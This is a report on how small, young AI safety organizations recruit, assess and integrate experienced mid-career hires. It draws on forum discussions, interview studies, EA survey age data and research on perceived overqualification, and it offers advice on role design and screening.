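# Experienced hires in young AI safety organizations: seniority mismatch and cultural friction

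## Young organizations, experienced hires and what is known about them

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and tries to prevent it. Some of its organizations do technical research, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, examining the inner workings of neural networks and designing ways to keep AI systems under human control. Others advise governments, develop policy or campaign. Still others do fieldbuilding, the field's term for running training programs, giving career advice, steering donations and matching candidates with employers. As the field has grown, it has begun attracting people with long careers in government, law, consulting, technology or health care. In this report, an experienced hire is a person with roughly ten or more years of professional work, mostly outside AI safety, who joins or applies to one of these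 organizations.

The employers are mostly small and new. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations and estimates their combined staff at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 115 entries, 85 date from 2020 or later. The median technical entry has five workers, and only 15 of the 70 have more than ten.

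The count is rough. McAleese used an AI search tool to find organizations and estimated their headcounts from their websites. The list mixes independent nonprofits with university groups, government bodies and the safety teams of large companies, and one organization, Apart Research, appears twice with different headcounts. One commenter objected that many people do safety work at institutions that aren't labeled as AI safety organizations. Another, who worked at a listed Cambridge center with 25 counted staff, thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count. These problems don't much change the general picture of many tiny employers, and an employer with five people is unlikely to have a personnel department. There does not seem to be a better total for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring over roughly three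 years, lists a reliable headcount among the things still missing.

### Where the staff came from

Many AI safety organizations drew their first staff, funders and habits from effective altruism (EA), the movement for doing the most good with evidence and reasoning. The other main source was academic research, and the usual route into the field still reflects it. A newcomer reads, takes a course, wins a place on a research fellowship (a mentored training program, often lasting a few months) and then looks for a job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people finishing technical research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, although many of the programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The same route supplies managers. The review suggests that a significant share of leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or used to be researchers, though it has no statistics on this.

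Everyone else is usually called a generalist, the field's word for staff in operations, management, communications and similar work. Operations covers the work that keeps an organization running, such as contracts, payroll and recruitment. The word "generalist" is awkward because many generalists are specialists by training. It covers both a finance director with twenty years in charities and a recent graduate who books rooms. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organizations can usually fill finance and legal posts from outside the field, but they tend to want people who already know the field for program or talent management.

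Context means working knowledge of the field, including its organizations, arguments, people, history and customs. The forum writer gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, singled out lack of context as the least obvious reason why employers turn down people with the right skills early in a hiring process. Context is different from value alignment, which here means sharing an organization's mission and its view of which risks matter most, not the alignment of AI systems. A hospital administrator who worries a great deal about AI but could not name three organizations working on it has value alignment but little context. Someone who has spent years at EA meetups and mainly wants an interesting job may know the field well without sharing an organization's mission.

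The distinction matters because the two are easy to confuse in an interview, and because employers say they struggle to find experienced people who have both. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the market for senior operations posts as offering mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". This evidence is anecdotal, as the review says, and it doesn't show how many of the supposedly unaligned seniors cared but lacked the vocabulary to show it. The review also paraphrases a grantmaker, who had started young, as saying that traits such as value alignment don't depend on experience, so it is usually better to hire a young person who has them and allow time to learn. Many employers seem to have reached the same conclusion.

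A work test is a timed task that resembles the job, which a candidate completes during the hiring process, often for pay. In a work trial, the candidate does real or realistic work with the team for one or more days before any offer. People in the field use the terms loosely, and some call a task of a few hours a "trial".

### What experienced people complain of

Four complaints recur: the hiring steps seem built for juniors, a long record elsewhere counts for little, the manager has less experience than the newcomer, and the norms and vocabulary are unfamiliar. Patrick Gruban summarized them in a March 2025 comment on Bar's *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Gruban had heard of EA at 40 and was 50 when he wrote the comment. He works with Successif, which helps mid-career and senior people move into work on AI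 risk.

He wrote that experienced professionals sometimes complain that an organization approached them about a job and then made them start at the first stage of hiring. He understood their frustration. Until his late forties he had never applied for a job, because he got work through people he knew. Timed work trials often seemed to him to favor fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason quickly about new problems, which is typically higher in younger people. They gave candidates less chance to show crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and judgment that build up over a working life. Some of the people he hears from also describe unprofessional treatment during hiring. Others get the job and then find that an organization led by people with little leadership experience doesn't value their expertise.

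Gruban discusses norms mainly by describing how organizations judge commitment. Some look for hard-to-fake signals, such as volunteering, networking, attending conferences and retreats, or making a pledge. A parent with a full-time job has little room for any of these. He also found that people his age often felt out of place in a local EA group full of younger members, though he enjoyed long philosophical discussions with people twenty years younger.

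Gruban was passing on what people had told him. He gave no count, and people who are content have less reason to vent to a career adviser, so his account can't show how common the problem is. Others in the same discussion saw it differently. Karen Singleton, who described herself as an older participant, had never felt judged for her age. David Reinstein, then 48, suspected that some older people feel disrespected in a movement with young leaders and little regard for seniority or credentials, but he thought the low regard for credentials was probably a good thing. People disagree about that last point. An organization that ignores titles may be discarding useful information or may just be refusing to reward years served, depending on whether it has some other way to tell what a person can do.

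### How young is the field?

People in and around AI safety routinely call it young, and the figures they cite come mostly from the EA community. The research organization Rethink Priorities runs the longest series, the EA Survey. It reported a mean age of 27 and a median of 25 in 2014, rising to 31 and 28 in 2018 and 2019 and falling to 30 and 27 in 2020. In the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, the mean was 32.4 and the median 31.

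In the discussion under Bar's post, David Moss, who works on the survey, gave the 2024 median age as 31 and the mean as 22.4. That mean cannot be right, because the younger half of respondents would have to average below 14. The survey's own report gives 32.4, so the comment presumably has one wrong digit.

Bar walked around EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2025 and guessed that the average age was in the mid-twenties. A commenter with access to the event's feedback survey replied that respondents had a mean age of 30 and a median of 29, and that people consistently guess too low. The correction is useful beyond that conference because much of the talk about the field's youth is based on similar impressions.

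Neither figure describes an organization's staff. The EA Survey reaches students, donors and people in ordinary jobs as well as nonprofit staff. In 2024, 23.3 percent of respondents were studying, and only 28.7 percent gave full-time work on an impactful cause as their main approach to doing good. That category includes work on global health, animal welfare and other causes as well as AI. The survey team cannot check how representative its sample is, because nobody knows the true composition of the EA community, but it suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond. The conference figure covers only attendees who filled in a feedback form.

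The age profile may partly result from deliberate choices. Commenters in *Are older people overlooked within EA* objected that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences, explicitly gave mid- and late-career professionals low priority; one dated the plans to 2021. Moss doubts that outreach to students explains much, because university groups account for a small minority of recruits. In the 2024 survey, the average age at first involvement was 26.7, some years above the typical undergraduate's age, and it has been rising slowly.

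There appears to be no published age distribution for staff of AI safety organizations. The closest evidence is a remark by one interviewee in a 2026 study that colleagues in AI safety were on average much younger than those in any other sector where the interviewee had worked. Fellowships publish more about themselves than most employers do, but they leave out ages too. MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, describes its applicants by education and enrollment in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). In the ninth cohort, 28 percent of applicants reported a doctoral-level education and 35 percent a bachelor's. Most people with a doctorate are past their early twenties, but the degree indicates little else about their age.

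Individual biographies show that some people do arrive from other careers, so "everyone is 25" is too simple. The MATS staff page lists a research manager who spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. Lena Ohlson, on the operations staff of an AI evaluation organization, has worked in recruiting for more than eight years. The experience listed in both biographies falls slightly short of the ten-year threshold, and staff pages are not a representative sample.

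The community figures do suggest that age gaps are likely. Someone with fifteen years of work experience is probably at least in their late thirties, and so older than most people in either survey. It is plausible that their manager would also be younger than them, but no published figure confirms this.

### Two interview studies and their authors

Most of the detailed testimony about experienced people and AI safety employers comes from two articles that Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili published on the EA Forum in 2026. *AI safety is maturing: is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws mainly on interviews with organizations, and its follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, draws mainly on interviews with experienced professionals.

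Both authors were trying to enter the field at their own expense. Linnik had built up operations in architecture and IT consultancy firms and had been working full-time on the career change since July 2025. He had applied to four of the six generalist programs he could find, and one accepted him. Ismaili had led technology teams in data consulting, taught computer science and worked on training language models. She found that the openings were either for researchers or purely operational, with little in between for someone like her. They acknowledge that these experiences affected their judgment, because they expected to find a gap after encountering one and began with a solution in mind, a fellowship for particular kinds of generalist.

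For the first interview study, Linnik and Ismaili approached about 20 organizations, and twelve replied. They completed seven interviews and received one written response. One of the seven was a second interview with the same person, so the evidence comes from no more than seven people. All were senior staff who ran organizations or teams, and they spoke for themselves, not their employers. Most worked in fieldbuilding or governance, and technical research groups were hardly represented. The questions covered how organizations find candidates, how they judge fit, which posts are hardest to fill and whether the field as a whole is short of generalists. Linnik and Ismaili used an AI model for a first sorting of the answers into themes, then checked all of it by hand. They ran out of time well before interviews stopped raising new themes, and they call the results directional.

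The second interview study is larger and focuses mainly on candidates. It draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with professionals making a serious effort to join the field and seven with organization leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, and some had more than 30. Thirteen described the move as the most complicated career transition they had made.

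Most of the professionals interviewed got in touch through the outreach around the first article, which had argued that outsiders face an unreliable path into AI safety. Someone who had found a job in six weeks would have had less reason to respond. The authors also did not separate people who had already found a position from those still looking, and they ask whether doing so would have changed the findings. So when they report that seven interviewees raised some point, it would be wrong to turn that count into a percentage of experienced applicants.

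Even so, the two studies are more useful than their size suggests, because employers and applicants agree on several matters despite having opposite reasons to slant their accounts. Some employers said they find credentials from outside the field hard to interpret, and applicants complained of not knowing which credentials count. This agreement is decent evidence that a problem exists, but we can infer very little from it about how common the problem is, or whether rejected applicants would have done the job well.

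### Performance and retention

Settling that last question would require a study that follows experienced hires after they start and compares them with younger hires in similar posts. No such study seems to exist for AI safety. Linnik and Ismaili did not track anyone over time. Michaels (2024) studied job seekers in EA in *Thank You For Your Time*, which also does not cover what happens after people are hired.

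The closest quantitative work covers a single vacancy at an EA organization. In *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer*, AK. and West (2022) examined which characteristics of the 85 applicants for a software job at the Centre for Effective Altruism correlated with passing each hiring stage. The applicants averaged 9.4 years of experience. Experience made no visible difference at the initial screening, where each additional year multiplied the odds of passing by 1.01. At the trial task, each additional year multiplied the odds by 0.90, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.03.

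AK. and West concluded that experience had little predictive power, which is fair for their purpose of finding a screening shortcut. But their analysis provides very little evidence about experienced people. Only eight candidates passed the trial task. Compounded over ten years of experience, the interval runs from odds one-twentieth as good to odds a third better, which is consistent with either a heavy penalty for experience or a modest advantage. The outcome is also the employer's verdict during hiring, so the analysis could not detect whether the trial task undervalued experience.

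*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings mentors later gave them for skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Across three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each, the application data explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in ratings. Employers should therefore be modest about predicting performance from a written application. The features included neither age nor years of work, so the study can't show whether older fellows do better or worse than younger ones.

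On retention, MATS (2026) found in a 2025 survey of 123 former fellows that most of those who replied were working in AI safety. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those who had stayed in the field were more likely to do so. MATS did not break the results down by age or previous career, so the survey cannot show whether people who came to the field late are more likely to leave.

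## Defining the role, its level and the form of engagement

Before advertising a post, an organization has to decide whether the work calls for long experience, context or both. The decision affects the title, the pay, who is likely to apply and whether the organization needs an employee at all. In an invented but ordinary case, an AI safety research group has 15 staff, expects to have 25 within a year and wants its first head of operations. One of its two directors now looks after budgets and recruitment, and a colleague two years out of university runs payroll, travel and the office.

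### Experience, context or both

In his article on why employers turn down skilled professionals, gergo (the forum name of Gergő Gáspár) drew a map on which both people and jobs have a place. The vertical axis shows skill and the horizontal axis shows context. He argues that the closer people are to the top right, the better their chances of landing a job and having a large impact. An experienced hire typically starts at the top left, with a lot of skill and little context. Someone who has spent two years organizing a university AI safety group might start near the bottom right. (In the Substack version, gergo's text swaps the two axes.)

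The map is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, and the accompanying list of jobs is more useful. He expects context to matter less in operations, marketing and communications, in niche subjects such as information security, and in experimental technical work such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. He expects it to matter more in fieldbuilding, theoretical research, broad policy and strategy work, fundraising from donors inside the field, and middle and upper management.

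A head of operations belongs on both lists, as an operations worker and as a manager. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* uses "hard" operations for the finance and legal posts that outsiders can usually fill, and "soft" operations for program and talent management. According to the review, almost every operations post in a small organization requires some familiarity with AI safety, while larger organizations have many posts that don't. This is plausible because in a group of 15, the person who runs payroll probably also answers applicants' questions and helps decide which visiting researcher gets a desk.

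For the invented group, it helps to ask what would go wrong with each task if the new person lacked experience, and what would go wrong if they lacked context.

| Task | If the person lacks experience | If the person lacks context |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll, contracts and accounts | Legal or tax errors that may surface a year later | Little harm |
| Recruiting ten people in a year | Slow rounds and inconsistent decisions | Some good applicants look odd on paper |
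| Managing the junior colleague | Poor supervision and perhaps a resignation | Little harm |
| Advising on which research team to expand | Unrealistic costs and schedules | Bad advice, confidently given |

Three of the four tasks depend mainly on experience. The directors could make the fourth decision themselves at first and ask the new person only what each option would cost. The new person therefore needs long experience on the first day, but only enough context to follow the discussion, and can gain more context later. People in the field disagree about how quickly an outsider can do so.

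Employers can also overstate how much a job depends on inside knowledge. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are almost no pools of people with fieldbuilding experience outside the AI safety community, apart from EA community builders. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since no professional community brings them together and their job titles rarely include the word "fieldbuilding". Another commenter still found the claim astounding, arguing that environmental, labor, religious and voter registration movements have decades of experience in this kind of work, and that the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every US state. The author's reply is reasonable, but employers who mistake the difficulty of finding suitable people for a lack of them will stop looking.

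### The case for a junior insider

Many employers prefer a younger person who already knows the field, even for a senior post, partly to avoid endless arguments. For senior jobs that demand a lot of context and value alignment, gergo expects hiring managers to choose someone less experienced over an experienced professional, often older than they are, who might argue with them about which AI risks matter most. He also expects them to assume that older people are harder to persuade, which he thinks is probably true on average.

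In a small organization, if one of three people in the leadership meeting thinks the group should work on a different problem, every budget discussion can reopen the question. But age is a poor predictor of such disagreement. An employer can ask candidates what they think about AI risk and what has changed their minds in the past, and a generalization about older people adds very little to their answers. Rejecting someone because of their age is also illegal in many countries.

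Another reason is that experience may teach less than it appears to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports this argument from an anonymous AI governance grantmaker, who was replying to critics who thought such grantmakers had too little hands-on experience of advocacy. People learn from experience when they can see the results of their actions and tell what caused them. In policy work, a lobbyist may brief a legislator and see the bill fail two years later, after dozens of other people have tried to influence it. Even if the bill passes, nobody may know for years whether the law reduced any catastrophic risk. The grantmaker pointed out that advocates often disagree strongly about which actions helped, which suggests that even they have learned little about it. The grantmaker also argued that a senior person who moves into grantmaking has to give up other valuable work, and that experienced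 outsiders do not always turn out well.

The argument about feedback is strongest for judgments about which policies make the world safer. Other parts of policy work give much faster feedback. A lobbyist learns within days whether an official read a memo, and within a few years which committee staff return calls. The argument hardly applies to operations, because staff notice by the end of the month if payroll has gone wrong.

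Giving an operations role to a junior insider also has drawbacks. In Linnik and Ismaili's first round of interviews, one participant described operations teams run by people without an operations background, who made decisions as researchers would. The organization had to correct their work and pay for more training. Roughly the same would happen in the invented group if the junior colleague took over everything tomorrow.

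### The shortage of senior people

Employers generally do not say that they have enough senior staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on interviews and unpublished data, describes heads of operations and chiefs of staff as particularly scarce. It argues that a vacancy in either role can stop an organization from growing, and that a good head of operations may allow it to hire several more researchers.

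In 2025 the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations about their hiring needs. According to its *Survey results*, several leaders said a fellowship or course could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant work, enough context for a job outside technical research. One to three years of policy experience also seemed to be plenty for policy jobs. Yet the leaders found excellent chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to hire.

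These answers are compatible if most vacancies are open to people early in their careers and the shortage is in a few demanding posts. But 80,000 Hours did not publish how many of the 38 gave each answer or which jobs they had in mind. The survey is decent evidence that employers rarely insist on ten years of experience, but much less evidence about whether they would benefit from it.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that they struggle most to find people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work without close supervision. A candidate's record could be many years of work or a few impressive projects. In BlueDot's examples, a policy lead has worked directly with government and has a strong network there, and a communications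 lead has managed large budgets. Because few people have five years of direct experience in AI safety, employers accept achievements from other fields if the candidate can explain why the work matters to them. BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course for gaining context, so it has some interest in presenting missing context as easy to fix.

These employers want people who can work independently, and years of work are at best a rough sign of that. The invented group could therefore define its requirement as the ability to move payroll to a new provider and recruit ten people without a director checking each step. A 29-year-old who has done both would qualify, but a 55-year-old who has only supervised others doing them might not.

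### An outsider's route to promotion

A strong, experienced candidate may have little interest in the mission. Chris Leong, who used to run the fieldbuilding group AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, sees two options. An employer can hire such a person but severely limit how far they can rise, which may create odd dynamics, or it can require reasonable value alignment and an ability to understand strategy from the start. He thinks the first option might work for a specialist such as an accountant, who may be happy to remain an accountant. Even then, he sees a downside for the field, because another organization might later hire the accountant for a job that doesn't suit them. Leong added that he had relatively little management experience.

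The second option can be less demanding than it sounds. In the discussion under gergo's article, David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, said he wanted people who focus on impact and have thought seriously about AI risk and the possibility that powerful AI will arrive soon. He did not much mind whether they knew the field's people, events or jargon, though he warned that he might be in a minority.

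A cap on promotion would suit the hypothetical group's bookkeeper but not its head of operations, who will attend leadership meetings, see every budget and be an obvious candidate to run the organization if a director leaves. The group should therefore require value alignment for this post, and can ask candidates to explain in their own words why the work matters. An employer that does cap promotion should say so before the person accepts, because an experienced hire who gives up a senior career and discovers the limit two years later has good reason to feel misled.

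### Writing the job description

Many experienced applicants first notice an organization's uncertainty about a role in the job advertisement. Five of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described roles that employers seemed to have put together from whatever work nobody was doing, so that one advertisement covered several jobs. Four had trouble with titles that had no equivalent in other industries. A smaller number named professions, including product management and strategic communications, that the field did not yet treat as distinct. One person with about fifteen years in senior digital product work found that organizations could not identify any use for those skills.

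A five-person organization has to combine some functions in one role. But an experienced candidate has usually done one of those functions at a high level and the others not at all, while a 25-year-old has done each of them a little. An advertisement that combines finance, events, social media and recruitment will therefore tend to favor the younger applicant, even if the employer mainly needs someone who can fix the finances. Linnik and Ismaili suggest that employers try splitting the functions and using job titles familiar outside the field.

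A familiar job title can cover very different jobs. Mark Aiken, who was looking for work in the field, pointed out that a chief of staff shapes strategy in some organizations and is essentially an administrative assistant in others. He also compared two possible advertisements for the same human resources post. He might apply if the organization asked for an HR manager and mentioned rapid recruitment, which he had done, but if it asked for an HR specialist to set pay and handle compliance in several countries, he would see that he lacked some of the expertise and not apply.

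Aiken was taking part in a discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), a June post in which a freelance web designer described six months of volunteering, courses and networking that had not yet led to paid work in the field. One commenter suggested that people should say the field is short of highly skilled generalists, not just generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how an advertisement could express that and explained what was wrong with each way he had considered.

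He thought "senior" was acceptable but that in many fields it meant "old", so it would deter talented young people and attract untalented old ones. Inviting anyone who *can* do a certain task would be ideal, but without an objective test it would mostly select for self-confidence. Inviting anyone who *has* done the task is easier to judge but excludes people who have only done something similar. The phrase "highly skilled generalist" seemed pretentious and would also select for self-confidence. Asking trusted contacts for names would work but would keep him from hiring outside his circle.

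Brittany Miller objected to the remark about old people and asked whether West was reluctant to hire them. She said that many of the people asking questions at a recent BlueDot session on generalists were convinced they were experiencing age discrimination. West said he was not reluctant, and that he himself ticked the box for 20 or more years of experience on conference applications. He wanted a word that referred only to skill, and "senior" also referred to years. Aiken proposed "specialist", as in "finance specialist".

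West has identified a real problem, since years of experience don't always match skill. But his phrasing also shows why older applicants are wary, because anyone who reads only that sentence learns that the person hiring expects "senior" to attract bad older candidates. Aiken's word avoids age but doesn't suggest that the post involves managing anyone. It is probably better to use an ordinary title and show the level through the description of the tasks.

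The hypothetical group could advertise for a "Head of Operations" who will manage one person, be responsible for a stated budget and build the systems needed to grow from 15 staff to 25. It could ask for someone who has led operations through similar growth or can show comparable work. This combines two of West's options and reduces the weakness of each. The description should leave out events and social media, which have little to do with why the group is hiring.

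### Hiring someone below their former level

The strongest applicant might have managed a team of twelve as operations director of a health charity with 120 employees. The new job comes with a team of one, so the directors may worry that the applicant will be bored or resentful, or will leave within a year.

Researchers study this situation as perceived overqualification, a person's belief that their skills, education and experience exceed what the job requires. *Overqualification at Work* (2021), a research review, distinguishes two groups of theories about its effects. Theories based on motivation predict problems because people who feel underused have less reason to make an effort, while theories based on capability predict benefits because these people have more skills than the job needs.

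*Capable Fish or Deficient Ponds* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found support for both in 251 samples with 87,229 employees in total. Feeling overqualified had practically no correlation with performance of the job's core tasks (0.002, where a perfect correlation would be 1 or −1). But people who felt overqualified reported lower commitment to their organization (−0.39) and lower well-being at work (−0.31), and they were somewhat more likely to behave in ways that harmed the organization or their colleagues (0.22).

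The near-zero result for performance seems to come from effects that cancel out. In the statistical model, each standard deviation of perceived overqualification lowered performance by 0.02 standard deviations through weaker reasons to make an effort and by 0.06 through worse feelings about work, but raised it by 0.06 through greater confidence and sense of control. All three effects are small. On this evidence, the invented group has little reason to fear that the charity director will do the job badly, but more reason to worry about whether the director will be happy in it.

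Feeling overqualified was more strongly associated with worse feelings about work in samples with older workers, by roughly 0.1 for every ten years of average age, and in richer countries. The age result compares whole samples with different average ages, so it may not hold for an older and a younger person in the same office. More generally, feeling overqualified may be a consequence of unhappiness at work as well as a cause. Liao and colleagues found a weaker link between feeling overqualified and people's reasons to make an effort when studies measured the two at different times (−0.20) than when they measured them at once (−0.37).

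The usual explanation for the bad feelings is that people expect a job that uses their qualifications and feel deprived when they don't get one. Michael Harari, who led an earlier meta-analysis covering 25 years of research, described this explanation in a summary from Florida Atlantic University. If it is right, someone who knowingly takes a smaller job for the sake of the mission may suffer less than someone who takes one because nothing better is available. Most experienced hires in AI safety presumably belong to the first group, although no study appears to have tested this among them.

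Employers may be able to reduce the harm of overqualification by giving people more control over their work. Erdogan and Bauer (2009), in *Perceived Overqualification and Its Outcomes*, studied 244 sales associates in 25 stores of a Turkish retail chain. Feeling overqualified was less strongly linked to dissatisfaction, wanting to leave and actually leaving among staff who felt more empowered, which roughly means having autonomy and influence over their work. Staff who felt overqualified also sold more, regardless of how empowered they felt.

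A later master's thesis, Meyer's *The Relationship Between Perceived Overqualification and Job Attitudes and Behaviors* (2020), supports part of this. Meyer concluded that the link between feeling overqualified and harmful behavior was avoidable, but that people who felt overqualified were less emotionally committed to their organization however empowered they felt. With autonomy, people may therefore stay and behave well without feeling attached to their employer. Evidence from a single retail chain and a thesis is too limited to rely on heavily, but the advice is easy to follow.

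Relations with colleagues also matter. *Perceived Overqualification at Work* (Erdogan, Karaeminogullari et al., 2020) found that employees who felt overqualified gave their colleagues less help. As a result, colleagues sought their advice less often, but only when these employees fitted poorly with the organization. Such fit is close to what AI safety employers call value alignment, so the finding is a modest argument for insisting on value alignment when someone takes a step down. *A Relational Model of Perceived Overqualification* (Erdogan, Deng et al., 2018) found a similar role for social skill. Colleagues were less accepting of people who felt overqualified and had little interpersonal influence, and supervisors then rated those people's work lower. This did not happen to people who felt overqualified but had more influence.

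The hypothetical group should write real authority into the post. The head of operations could choose the payroll and recruitment systems, spend up to an agreed amount without asking, and redesign the hiring process. Before making an offer, the directors should also describe the routine tasks, such as maintaining the laptop spreadsheet, that an experienced candidate may not have done for many years.

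### Contracts and advice instead of a job

Some of the work may not require an employee. Aiken suggested that organizations turn more generalist work into short projects, such as writing a communications strategy, improving recruitment or reviewing templates for legal agreements. The organization gets something useful even if the relationship goes no further, and the newcomer gains context and work to show others. Marais was considering a service to connect skilled freelancers with AI safety organizations, after discussing with the founder of a similar project how little EA organizations use freelancers.

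Contracts can also suit people who don't want to join the community. LeahC, commenting on gergo's article, described connecting lobbyists with 20 to 40 years of experience to organizations working on policy. She wrote that EA organizations can seem strange to people with established careers, and that a short project lets both sides part without hard feelings. An experienced lobbyist can help a client get a meeting without having a view on how soon AI will surpass human abilities.

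A short contract project works best when it has a clear end product and someone inside the organization can explain what it is for. It works badly when the organization does not yet know what it needs, which is often why it wants an experienced person. The financial risk also falls mostly on the contractor. Someone with a mortgage and a permanent job elsewhere cannot easily resign for a three-month project, so an employer that insists on one may lose the people it most wants to attract. Marais had heard of people in the field being taken advantage of, because newcomers who care about AI risk often have to work for free before anyone will pay them. Organizations can avoid adding to this problem by paying for project work from the first day.

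An organization also should not assume that an overqualified person will mind less because the job is short. *Reacting to Perceived Overqualification* (2023) reports that employees on temporary contracts organized their work less well if they felt overqualified, while there was no significant link among permanent staff. Unexpectedly, the same problem appeared among people who had been in their jobs for a long time. Independent consultants may react differently from temporary employees.

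In an advisory arrangement, experienced people keep their existing jobs and contribute a few hours a month. gergo would like to see newcomers with long careers team up with younger people who know the field but lack the experience to raise money for ambitious projects. The closest example he knew was Agile for Good, which connects younger people in EA and AI safety with experienced consultants. An adviser can review a budget or prepare a young manager for a difficult conversation, but they will not be in the office when a payment fails, and they can only help with problems the younger person has recognized.

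The invented group's work is continuous and includes managing someone, so permanent employment makes more sense than a project. The group can still pay a lawyer for a one-off review of its employment contracts, which would remove one of the most specialized requirements from the job advertisement. Organizations in the field do hire outsiders for such posts. According to the page for the panel discussion *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, Joping Chai became people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, after working at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. This is one success, chosen for a panel on how to enter the field, so it doesn't show how often such hires work out.

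The group also needs a plan in case nobody suitable applies. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that some professionals had met employers who openly preferred an empty post to the risk of a wrong hire. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial services replied that employers there largely accept wrong hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts open. Small nonprofits have less room for error than financial firms, but a vacancy also takes up their staff's time. If each of the group's two directors spends one day a week covering the work, a six-month search uses 52 working days. After six months, the group would probably do better to promote the junior colleague to operations manager, pay an experienced adviser for one day a week, and set a date for the directors to decide whether to advertise again.

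## Judging experience gained outside the field

Many experienced applicants are rejected when their applications are first read. One organization in Linnik and Ismaili's second round of interviews received 670 applications for one special projects post. Estimates of the time spent reading each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so a first pass through all 670 would take about 6 to 56 hours.

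In 30 seconds, a reader can do little more than look for names they recognize. They can learn something from a well-known fellowship because they know roughly how hard it is to get into and have probably met people who did it. "Deputy director, provincial health authority" may describe a much bigger job, but the reader would have to find out how large the authority is, what a deputy director decides there and whether this one was any good. Three organizations reported difficulty reading credentials from outside the field. Linnik and Ismaili's first round of interviews suggests this is because hiring managers who have spent most of their careers inside AI safety or EA don't know the signals used in consulting, government or industry.

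Nine candidates said they did not know which signals mattered to employers. One with a decade of product experience was told to demonstrate agency by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count, or with whom. Another tried presenting the same career in different ways because they couldn't tell whether a given employer cared more about commitment or competence. Some employers may not know either. A person who matches candidates to jobs described requests to screen for taste, judgment and a unique online presence, none of which had a shared definition.

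Employers also have some good reasons to distrust an impressive CV. AI writing tools make it easy to produce one that fits the job advertisement perfectly, and a recruiter told Linnik and Ismaili about applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. One organization found that candidates with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This is one organization, and trials can mislead too, but a hiring manager who has seen such results will probably give less weight to the next candidate's long experience.

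### When missing context looks like missing commitment

Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions that were meant to assess candidates' values but tested their familiarity with the community. The questions covered which events a candidate had attended, which programs they had joined and whether they knew the vocabulary. People mostly gain this familiarity by spending time in the community, whatever they think about AI risk.

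An employer wants someone who cares about the mission but can't observe that directly, so it asks about things that committed people tend to have done, such as attending community events. This works fairly well if all the applicants come from the same community, because someone who could have gone to the events and never did is probably less interested. It doesn't work for applicants from elsewhere. A hospital administrator who first read about AI risk last winter has had no chance to attend anything, so her answers look the same as those of an insider who wasn't interested enough to go.

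A values screen of this kind can also let through insiders who speak the field's language but care very little. Asking the values questions first makes things worse, because nobody ever examines the administrator's competence.

Some employers in the first round of interviews started with competence instead. They reasoned that anyone willing to apply at the field's salaries had already shown commitment. This seems too generous when one post attracts 670 applicants, some of whom presumably just need a job. A better fix is to ask about commitment with questions an outsider can answer. A candidate who has thought about the subject can answer "What would convince you that the risk is overstated?" without having met anyone who works on it. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager, made a similar distinction in the discussion under gergo's article. He expects applicants to know the idea that AI might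 develop very fast, but not jargon such as "takeoff speed".

Hiring managers can also misjudge a whole sector. A public health official with more than 20 years of experience, mostly in US federal, state and local government, wrote in a comment on the second interview study that several people had told her that former government employees were a poor fit for AI work because they were "too rigid and rule-bound". They said this in general conversations about changing careers and in connection with specific projects, never about a particular type of post. She thought it might be true of some government offices, but wrote that people in public health constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information and money. She added that many job advertisements ask for start-up experience without recognizing that people learn the same skills elsewhere.

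Her account is one person's, but the reasoning she met is common and has some basis, since people do carry habits from job to job. However, it judges candidates by a guess about their employer. An interviewer who worries about rigidity can ask the candidate to describe a rule they changed or ignored, and what happened next.

### Referrals in place of records

An employer that can't judge a candidate's experience from a CV can ask someone it trusts. A colleague who says "I worked with her for three years, she's excellent" has already judged what her experience is worth, which someone reading 670 CVs doesn't have time to do. In the first round of interviews, four people said personal connections were the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the rest implied it.

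Nobody has counted how many jobs organizations fill without an open hiring round. gergo wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if 30 to 50 percent of paid roles in the movement were filled this way. He included jobs filled from a short list of referrals, volunteering that turns into paid work, small contracts that lead to an offer, and people who raise money for their own projects. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that he had the same impression, but that the share depended heavily on seniority. He estimated that more than 80 percent of senior hires and about 20 percent of junior ones happen without a public posting.

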